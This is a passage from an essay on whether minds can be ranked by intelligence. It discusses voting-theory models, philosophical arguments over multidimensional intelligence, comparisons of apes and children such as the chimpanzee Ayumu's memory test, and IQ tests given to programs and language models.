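A consistent order requires the last rule, even though it would be absurd in an ordinary election. If one majority ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, only the environments in both majorities are certain to rank A above C, so they must be enough to win the vote on their own. In the toy case, E1 and E3 rank A above B, and E1 and E2 rank B above C. Only E1 is in both majorities, so it would have to count as a majority by itself, which would make it a dictator. The same happens with any finite number of environments, because the overlaps keep shrinking until only one environment is left.

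With infinitely many environments, the overlaps between majorities can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single environment. An ultrafilter is "free" if no single environment is a majority by itself. Each free ultrafilter gives an order that compares every pair of agents and has no cycles.

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Suppose we number the environments, and A does better in all the even-numbered ones while B does better in all the odd-numbered ones. The rules make one of these groups a majority but don't determine which, so some free ultrafilters put A ahead and others put B ahead. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence. He thinks this partly vindicates scholars who say that intelligence can't be defined.

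Under a free ultrafilter, no finite group of environments is a majority, so A could beat B on every test that anybody will ever give and still rank below B in the resulting order. Alexander criticises Legg and Hutter's measure for the opposite fault, its dependence on a few simple environments.

Combining two agents' strengths may not produce a higher-ranked agent. Suppose agent A does better than agent B whenever the first observation is an even number, and B does better whenever it is odd. A third agent could check the first observation and then act like whichever of the two does better in that case. This agent dominates both A and B, but one of Alexander's theorems implies that it ties with one of them. That is a serious defect in an order of general intelligence, since combining different strengths is much of what people mean by "general".

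Alexander cautions that Arrow's theorem assumes a voter's choice in one election places no limits on its choice in another, which is not true of the environments in the voting model. For example, an environment that gives A more reward than B and B more than C must also give A more than C. Other ways of combining the votes might therefore exist, though he suspects they would be hard to find.

### Squirrels, lamp posts and cargo ships

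Most people who object to ranking minds do so for a less technical reason, that intelligence seems to have many dimensions. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this argument in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which had fish near the bottom and people at the top. But all living species are equally evolved, he writes, because each comes from an unbroken line of three billion years of successful reproduction. He lists eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and thinks nobody could rank them correctly by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

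The comparison with evolution is weak. Species that have been evolving for the same length of time still differ in size and speed, so they could also differ in intelligence. The list of animals is a better argument because no single measurement would put them in order. But Kelly also predicts that no machine will do everything better than people do, since every design involves trade-offs. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His prediction only makes sense if we know what a machine that did everything better would be, and such a machine could fairly be described as smarter than humans.

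Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody this kind of argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day paper. They offer seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a person. In one, they argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will surely be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others. They admit in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

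The joke works because a cargo ship is obviously larger than a person, whether we measure length, height, width or weight. A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, so which is larger depends on what we measure. Kelly's inference fails because having many dimensions leaves some pairs unranked without making every comparison meaningless.

The parody does not show that any mind exceeds the human mind the way a ship exceeds the human body. All the usual measures of size go up when an object gets bigger, whereas every possible behaviour is rewarded in some computable environment. A similar list for size would have to include measures on which smaller objects do better, such as the ability to fit through a letterbox. One mind can therefore dominate another only over a stated set of tasks, and even this is unlikely unless minds that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. If two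 agents were equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, one of them would win all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. Dominance over people is even less likely for a mind whose strengths and weaknesses fall in different places from a human's.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of Kelly's argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But they argue that any weighting of all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score. They point out that people also depend on a narrow range of conditions. We can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi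 in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. They conclude that we can't infer general intelligence from a system's high IQ score or rule it out because the system makes a bizarre mistake.

Even if the weights are arbitrary, many comparisons will give the same result whichever weights we use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This suggests ranking one agent above another if every reasonable set of weights agrees, a rule between dominance and a single score. Suppose agent P earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three environments, and agent Q earns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. P does not dominate Q, because Q does better in the third. But P has the higher total under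 any weighting that gives the third environment less than five sixths of the weight. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that P is ahead, unless one of them thinks the third environment is almost all that matters.

### Realists, pluralists and Tim Crane

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements about AI to two views of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each of which makes sense only in its own environment, and that ranking different systems is impossible or meaningless. When larger language models improve on many tasks at once, realists see evidence of progress towards general intelligence,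 while pluralists see evidence that developers have optimised the models for human benchmarks.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. In a forest, navigating by landmarks would work better. Realists say that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a category that human observers impose, and that ants and people are solving different problems.

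I find the pluralist reply too strong, because an experimenter could let an ant and a small robot wander from a starting point and measure which gets back closer to it. This comparison needs a shared outcome, but the ant and the robot don't have to face the same problem in any deeper sense. The pluralists are still right that the experimenter chose the task and that a different task might have reversed the result.

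Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that helps a species survive counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They allow for intermediate positions, such as believing in a single underlying capacity but testing each ability separately because no universal test is feasible yet. Even a realist need not rank all minds in one order, since different systems might be the best possible for different amounts of time and memory.

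The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the realist view for another reason. In an interview, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), he says that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover because it is an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and unintelligent thinking is still thinking. We also apply it to people who are bad at logic but very good at understanding others, so restricting it to what IQ tests measure is a narrow stipulation. Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

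If Crane is right, no future discovery will settle the disputed cases the way we can settle which of two rooms is warmer with a thermometer. But evaluative judgements can still rank things. Teachers, for example, often agree that one essay is better than another in every respect they care about. Crane's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term and defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires a list of domains and a way to compare performance in each, but not an overall scale.

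### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two prominent AI researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

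Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

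LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because people have neither. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. General intelligence, as they understand Hassabis, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult.

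Hassabis's argument about Turing machines can't be used to rank minds by intelligence. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could also compute anything computable, so by this standard it equals every other universal machine. Garfinkel and colleagues parody this argument by claiming that people already have "universal largeness" because they can stand on each other's shoulders, so no machine could be larger than a person. LeCun's reply has a similar weakness, because every finite system, whether a mouse or a mathematician, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

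To compare minds, we have to say which problems we mean and how much time and memory is available. Hassabis's remark about chess and aeroplanes is more useful because he names particular achievements. People did not evolve to design aircraft, yet they learned to do it, and no other animal has. This is good evidence that people are unusually adaptable, although the examples are all things people wanted to do.

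Goldfeder and colleagues suggest superhuman adaptable intelligence as a different goal for AI research. A system would meet this goal if it could learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and could also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The first requirement is close to dominance over a set of tasks. It still uses human performance as the mark to beat, and somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

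## Experiments comparing people with other animals

Even when everyone agrees on a task, the way an experimenter presents it can determine who does well. In one standard test, an animal has to pull in a string with food tied to the far end. Gibbons did so badly at this that they seemed less intelligent than other apes. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck traced the trouble to their hands. Experimenters had laid the strings flat on the floor, and a gibbon's long, hooked fingers are good for swinging from branches but clumsy at picking up thin objects from a flat surface. When Beck raised the strings so that the gibbons could grasp them, the gibbons solved the problem.

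Elephants also failed early tests of whether they recognise themselves in a mirror, but the mirrors were much smaller than they were. In the standard test, an experimenter marks an animal's head where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watches whether it touches the spot. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror about two and a half metres square, which the animals could touch and look behind. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross above her eye. Only one of the three passed, but her success shows that the earlier failures had not proved elephants incapable of recognising themselves.

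Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe such cases by separating the task from the interface. They argue that a test meant for every kind of subject must keep the task exactly the same and change the interface to suit each one. One of their human examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until somebody realised that she could spell out words by blinking.

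Their criterion for a fair interface is that it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. An examiner could replace coloured lights with musical tones, for instance, as long as each colour has its own tone. They concede that this is not quite enough, because translating between forms can take work. A page in cipher contains the same information as the plain page but is much harder to read. A string on the floor hides nothing from a gibbon that can see it, so the gibbon results suggest that a fair interface also has to suit the animal's body. Experimenters often discover a poor fit only when somebody finds a version in which the animal succeeds.

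### One battery for apes and toddlers

*Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known attempt to give people and apes the same broad set of tests. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half and 138 apes, mostly chimpanzees and the rest orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of food hidden under a moving cup, judging which of two amounts is larger, and choosing a tool that works. Six were social, and included following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find food, and copying a demonstrated solution.

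On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and both ape species about half as often. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have a special set of social skills, which appear early and allow children to learn from the group they grow up in. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, one would expect the children to outperform the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

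The tie on the physical tasks depends on the age of the children. Four-year-olds would presumably have beaten the apes on both halves of the test, and one-year-olds might have lost on both. So the tie does not mean that a chimpanzee understands the physical world as well as a person does. The contrast between the two halves is the informative result, because no single stage of child development matches the apes' scores on both.

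In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) deny that the contrast reveals anything about evolution. They examined nine studies that reported a human advantage over apes in social understanding, including this one. In all nine, the researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, recruited the two groups differently, and used different procedures. The apes had also had much less practice with the relevant signals. German toddlers see adults point at things every day, whereas most of the apes had grown up in institutions where few people pointed at anything for them. The ages of the two groups overlapped in only one of the nine studies. Herrmann's apes were between 3 and 21 years old.

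Leavens and colleagues compare this with the US Army's intelligence tests in the First World War. Immigrants who had lived longer in the country scored higher, most likely because they knew more English and more about American life. The psychologist Carl Brigham instead concluded that the newer immigrants came from less intelligent stock, but later withdrew this claim.

Some of their examples show how much a single detail can matter. In one experiment, researchers placed one-year-old children less than two metres from a toy they couldn't reach, and about half pointed at it from where they were. The same researchers placed apes six metres from food, and all ten walked as close as they could before gesturing. The researchers concluded that only humans communicate in this way from a distance. When Leavens and other colleagues put food at roughly the children's distance from 166 chimpanzees,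 about half signalled without moving closer. In another study, eight apes did worse on average than children at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people and did about as well as the children.

The same apes, in the same cages and with the same human testers, kept up with the children on the battery's physical tasks. This is good evidence that captivity doesn't explain the apes' lower social scores, since bars, strangers and boredom should have lowered both scores. It is weaker evidence that the human testers don't explain them. The tester only sets out the cups in a physical task, but in a social task the ape has to interpret the gaze or gestures of a tester who belongs to the children's species. An equivalent test for children would have them interpret a chimpanzee's signals.

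A second defence concerns the apes' early lives. Many were orphans living in African sanctuaries, and early trauma might have harmed their development. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared 14 orphans with 14 mother-raised apes of about the same age and found that the two groups' cognitive performance was very similar. So the loss of a mother probably does not explain the low social scores. But the critics' main point was that the apes had not grown up with human pointing, which is also true of apes raised by their mothers. Better evidence on that point comes from a study by Jamie Russell and colleagues, which Leavens and colleagues cite as a refutation. Russell's team gave tests from the battery to a few apes who had grown up in close communication with people, and their scores were similar to those of the two-and-a-half-year-olds.

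Upbringing therefore seems to explain at least part of the social gap, though very few apes have been raised this way. Leavens and colleagues claim only that nobody has yet made a sound comparison of apes and children, not that they have shown the two to be equal. Ape scores are still more than noise. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested captive apes repeatedly on five tasks and found lasting differences between individuals. The animals' stable characteristics predicted these differences better than passing events did.

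Some newer experiments study the same question in both species without requiring either to understand a human gesture. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* describes one with 27 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Both the chimpanzees and the children sought information about two individuals interacting more readily than about one acting alone.

According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, other researchers have given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If intelligence were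 a ladder running from birds through monkeys to apes and people, we would expect clear steps between these groups. Either the steps are smaller than most people think or the battery is too coarse to detect them, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Ayumu and the numerals

In the most famous case of an animal beating people at a mental test, both species used the same interface. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes experiments at Kyoto University with six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young. The chimpanzees learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, wherever they appeared. In a harder version, the other numerals turned into white squares as soon as the chimpanzee touched the first one, so the animal had to remember where each had been.

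In the comparison with people, five numerals appeared on a screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. The shortest time was too brief for subjects to move their eyes around the screen. They then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 trials. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, but a young male chimpanzee called Ayumu did not. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, about twice as often as the students. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. They likened it to eidetic imagery, the rare ability to remember a detailed image of a scene after a glance.

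The conditions were described as exactly identical for the two species. The screen and timing were the same, but the chimpanzee Ayumu had practised similar tasks for a long time. In the comparison itself, he did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people reached Ayumu's level of accuracy after practising.

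Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students for longer. Each did 200 trials a day, five days a week, for a total of 15,000 trials in which five digits appeared for 650 milliseconds. In the last 200 trials, one student scored 100% and the other 98%. At the brief exposure the second student still scored 96.5%, well above Ayumu. After practice, these ordinary people's scores hardly fell when the exposure got shorter. Inoue and Matsuzawa had treated the same steadiness in Ayumu as a sign of an unusual kind of memory.

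These studies leave no good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people, but they don't show that the two species are equal at this task either. Nobody knows how much practice would count as the same for both, since the students had used numerals since early childhood and Ayumu had learned them from a touchscreen. Comparing how many trials each needs to reach 80% wouldn't solve this, because the students would start with a lifetime of reading experience. It is still remarkable that a chimpanzee can do something most people can't do without training.

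The result also depended on which chimpanzees were tested. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported this comparison for the best of the three young chimpanzees and the best of the three mothers. The mother, Ai, scored below the students' average, so an experimenter who had tested only her would have reached the opposite conclusion. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study of the same animals, again found that the young outperformed their mothers, and that mothers and their young worked in similar ways.

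The original claim has spread more widely than the correction. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins retracts his 2012 blog post "Chimps 1, Humans 0", which he wrote without knowing of Cook and Wilson's results from two years earlier.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

If hands, mirrors, upbringing and practice can all change the result of a comparison, perhaps they explain every difference that researchers have found between animal species. The psychologist Euan Macphail came close to this view. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he reviewed decades of experiments on fish, reptiles, birds and mammals and argued that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two non-human vertebrates. He thought scientists should accept the null hypothesis, that there is no difference, until an experiment showed otherwise. The people who argued over Yudkowsky's line all ranked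 the chimpanzee above the mouse, and Macphail would have wanted experimental evidence for that ranking.

He made an exception for people, who solve a much wider range of problems than any other animal. He attributed this to an inborn capacity for language, which helps with almost every kind of problem. In his view, people may otherwise have the same basic intelligence as other vertebrates.

Macphail's argument relies on contextual variables, which are features of an experiment, such as the type of reward or the movement required, that can make two species score differently even if they do not differ in intellect. An experimenter cannot make these variables equal for two species, because there is no sense in which a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested varying them one at a time instead. If goldfish fail a food-rewarded problem at every level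 of hunger while rats solve it at most levels, hunger does not explain the difference, and the experimenter can test the next variable.

This takes so long that few researchers did it, and Macphail pointed to several reported failures that later experiments had overturned. In 1981 one team reported that pigeons were much worse than rats at remembering which arms of a maze they had already visited, and suggested that pigeons have a poor memory for places. Four years later another team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the first team's rats.

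The dispute over goldfish lasted longer. Rats that are used to a reward of 256 food pellets and suddenly get 16 run more slowly than rats that have always had 16, as if disappointed. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down at all. Bitterman took this to mean that fish form no expectations about rewards. But rats don't always slow down either, for example when a sugar-water reward in a runway is reduced. Bitterman himself later found that goldfish can learn the kind of association that such expectations depend on.

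The null hypothesis is hard to refute because the only evidence against it is a failure that contextual variables cannot explain. A chimpanzee's success at a new problem shows nothing about pigeons until somebody has tried hard to teach pigeons the same thing. If the pigeons fail, somebody must still rule out the contextual variables, and that list has no end. Ruling out even one variable, for one ability in one species, can take months. A recent study in Edinburgh needed that long to establish, by testing eight chimpanzees, that their working memory "is not affected by the presence and activity" of zoo visitors.

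Macphail also set aside abilities that serve a single purpose. Songbirds learn songs and many other birds don't, but he did not count this as a difference in general intellect if the two groups did equally well on everything else. This is reasonable to a degree, but it makes his hypothesis compatible with many real differences between animal minds.

He was less demanding about language. When pigeons failed in a maze, he suspected a problem with the maze, but he took the lack of agreed success in teaching animals grammar as grounds for assuming that they can't learn it. In his defence, researchers had tried many different methods with apes, dolphins, sea lions and a parrot, which is closer to systematic variation than most experiments get.

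Most psychologists who commented on Macphail's article in 1987 disliked it, and two called his hypothesis an epitaph for their field. Opinion has since moved partly in his direction. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers on his claims, covering animals from eels and spiders to crows. Virtually all the papers agreed with him that species do not differ in kind, meaning that no animal has a mechanism of intelligence that others entirely lack. Most disagreed with him about differences of degree.

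Even this second verdict depends on the measure. Macphail had said that one species might do better than another by learning faster or by reaching a higher final level. Birds match the final level of primates in several tasks involving number and tool use, but more differences appear when the measure is speed or flexibility. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species and that some of what birds do goes beyond learning by association. They also recommend statistical methods that distinguish evidence for equality from a lack of data. This is a sensible response to Macphail, because a test with six animals will often miss a real difference.

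A species that solves a problem under almost any conditions has a more general ability than one that solves it only after an experimenter has adjusted the reward, the lighting and the apparatus. Macphail would say that both have the ability, but generality is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. On this view, sensitivity to context is itself something to measure.

### Anthropofabulation

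In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human performance. Someone who makes this mistake defines a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability qualifies, and also overestimates what people typically do.

His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees have had some success at taking account of what a rival can see when competing for food, but little when they have to cooperate. Some researchers count the competitive successes as a limited theory of mind. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues reply that a real theory of mind means reasoning about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli accepts that people don't reason this way in most everyday dealings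 with each other. If so, the animals have to meet a standard that people seldom meet.

People largely reconstruct their memories, and often report vivid memories of things that never happened. When a person says "I remember", others credit them with consciously replaying the experience, though they may not have done so. Yet some sceptics say that animals lack episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, because they cannot consciously replay the experience.

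Leavens and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Povinelli's group predicted that an animal with a deep understanding of attention would ignore a certain difference in where a person was looking. Three-year-old children ignored it and chimpanzees did not, so the researchers concluded that the children had the deeper understanding. Another team later gave the test to human adults, who responded as the chimpanzees had, which by the original reasoning would mean that adults understand attention less well than three-year-olds.

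Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote that any explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. In practice, this means using criteria that either species could meet, giving animals comparable learning histories where possible, and being as sceptical about people's reports of their own thinking as about an animal's behaviour. According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch had similarly objected that researchers asked for proof that apes acquire their local customs by imitation or teaching, but did not ask for the same proof about people.

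Buckner allows that sceptics can reach a correct verdict from a biased standard, and that exceptional human abilities deserve study. Povinelli could fairly reply that he wants to know what makes people different, and that a high standard is the right tool for that. The mistake is to treat the high standard as the only real form of an ability. It is also unclear how common this mistake is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such criticisms rest on claims about what comparative psychologists believe and do, which few people have studied systematically. Buckner has since applied the same idea to machines in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that critics examine a program's score closely but hardly examine the human score at all.

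### "As clever as a five-year-old"

Newspapers and some scientists describe an animal's ability by the age of a child who does equally well. Chimpanzee working memory shows how unstable such descriptions can be. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed many experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can keep one to three items in mind, while human adults can keep five to nine. They judge the chimpanzees' capacity comparable to that of a child of four or five. The chimpanzee figure originally came from differences in how well wild chimpanzees crack nuts. The human figure is a well-known estimate from 1956, and a later researcher estimates that people can attend to only about four items at once.

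In a 2019 experiment, researchers hid food in a set of boxes and let a chimpanzee open one at a time, with a 15-second wait after each choice, so that it had to remember which boxes it had already emptied. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best performers remembered at least four items and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. In University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, compares chimpanzees to seven-year-olds, specifying that he means on an intuitive task without extensive training. The BBC Science Focus headline omitted that qualification and described the working memory of chimpanzees in general as similar to that of seven-year-old children.

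Depending on the task and the individual animal, a chimpanzee's working memory matches that of a four-year-old child, a seven-year-old or, on Ayumu's task, a well-practised adult. These results conflict only if each is treated as a measure of the species' mental age.

A child's age, like a school grade, implies much more than a score. A five-year-old talks in sentences, follows a pointing finger and is still developing. The same score doesn't imply any of this about an adult chimpanzee that gets as many boxes right. The chimpanzee is fully grown, and in the wild it can find food, travel through a forest and deal with rivals without adult help, which no five-year-old could do.

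Such comparisons can still be useful when limited to one task. The statement "On the box task, the best chimpanzees did about as well as seven-year-olds" gives readers a fair idea of how hard the task is and how well the animals did. It is a norm-referenced score, with children as the norm group. The number of boxes is the criterion-referenced score for the same performance.

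## Intelligence tests and exams written for people, given to machines

Psychologists ask people to define rare words such as "investiture" because people who know many such words also tend to do better than others at arithmetic, visual puzzles and many tasks that no test includes. Psychologists can therefore learn a lot about a person in an hour. The inference works because people learn rare words through years of reading and conversation, and whatever helps with that, such as a good memory or good schooling, helps with much else. It fails for a printed dictionary, which defines more words than any person can but has none of the other abilities.

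### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a Perl program of about 960 lines that came close to the human average on a variety of IQ tests. It searched each question for keywords, without understanding English, and treated "what" or "insert" together with "number" or "sequence" as the sign of a number series. It then checked the numbers against a few common IQ-test patterns, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the last two numbers. Given 4, 7, 10, 13, it would find a constant difference of 3 and answer 16. It could also find letters that finish one word and start another, such as "se" for "wi" and "nt" (wise, sent), by trying everything in a word list.

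The program could do little else. It had no method for pictures, codes, grids of numbers or odd-one-out questions, and it couldn't work out who is tallest if A is taller than B and B is taller than C. When Sanghi and Dowe couldn't put a question to the program, they gave it the average score for a guess, such as a sixth of a point for a picture question with six options. They also reformatted most of the questions by hand, because a small change in wording could make the keyword search fail.

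| Test | Program's IQ |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. IQ Test | 108 |
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| IQ Test from Norway | 60 |
| IQ Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 |

The average depends heavily on Eysenck's tests, where the program's mean was about 105, compared with about 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe remark that it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another, and their program's range of 59 to 112.5 is close to that. An examiner who gave only one of Eysenck's tests would probably have taken the program for an ordinary adult, though one who saw all twelve results would have suspected something odd.

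### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, proposed a better test in *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011). He offered to have experts on human intelligence construct a new set of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ score. At the easier level, programmers could give the computer data first and methods for organising it afterwards. At the harder level, they had to supply all the methods before any data, and the computer had to organise the information by itself, as people do. He defended IQ tests by arguing that people face the same challenge when they take one. A machine prepared for a single feat would also be less likely to do well on a new and varied set of tests.

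Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agree that IQ tests are better for this purpose than chess or quiz shows. But the Perl program, an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, had already passed tests that were new to it, though Detterman had doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. The journal's editors could surely write a test to defeat it. Somebody would then improve the program, the editors would look for items that the new version failed, and after a few rounds the test would consist of whatever people can do and current machines can't. Websites already use such tests, called CAPTCHAs, to check that visitors are human by asking them to read distorted letters, but nobody considers these intelligence tests.

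Their other objections are statistical. Like Legg and Hutter, they see no suitable norm group for machines, since there is no average machine. Test designers also can't rank items by difficulty for machines, because a programmer can write one that solves the hardest items and fails the easiest. The correlations between tasks and general ability found in people don't carry over to machines either. Completing a series is a good indicator of a person's general ability, but simple programs do it well. Most computers of the time couldn't read distorted letters, a task that probably indicates very little about a person. IQ tests also leave out some abilities that almost everyone has. For example, examiners have no reason to check whether an adult can cope with a reworded question, because nearly all adults can, so the Perl program lost no points for being unable to do it.

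Detterman's harder level is a reasonable answer to programs of that kind, whose author studied IQ tests and wrote a rule for each common type of question. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. Language models therefore come closer to meeting his conditions than anything that existed in 2011, but they raise a different problem because their training text may include the test.

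### IQ scores of language models

Most of the IQ scores for AI models quoted in newspapers come from the website TrackingAI, which uses the free online *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing, and reports scores only between 85 and 145. In March 2024, according to *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), GPT-4 did too badly on the images to get a score, partly because it misread them. When the tester described each puzzle in words, as if to a blind person, the model averaged 13 correct answers, for an IQ of 85. The tester extended the scale below 85 at three points per question and calculated that random guessing would earn 63.5.

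Two years later the best models had reached 145, the highest score the test can report. TrackingAI gives some models the original pictures and others a description in words, and Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) lists the results of both versions for April 2026:

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
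| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus is 57 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro in words and 63 points behind it in pictures. As with the gibbons and their strings, the ranking depends on the interface. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 in words corresponds to about nine correct answers, when guessing would produce about six. Because the same model got a perfect score on the pictures, the low score probably comes from a problem in how it received the questions or returned its answers. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that TrackingAI may repeat a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, and then counts the latest reply. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 73 on the public puzzles and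 130 on a set that TrackingAI keeps off the internet.

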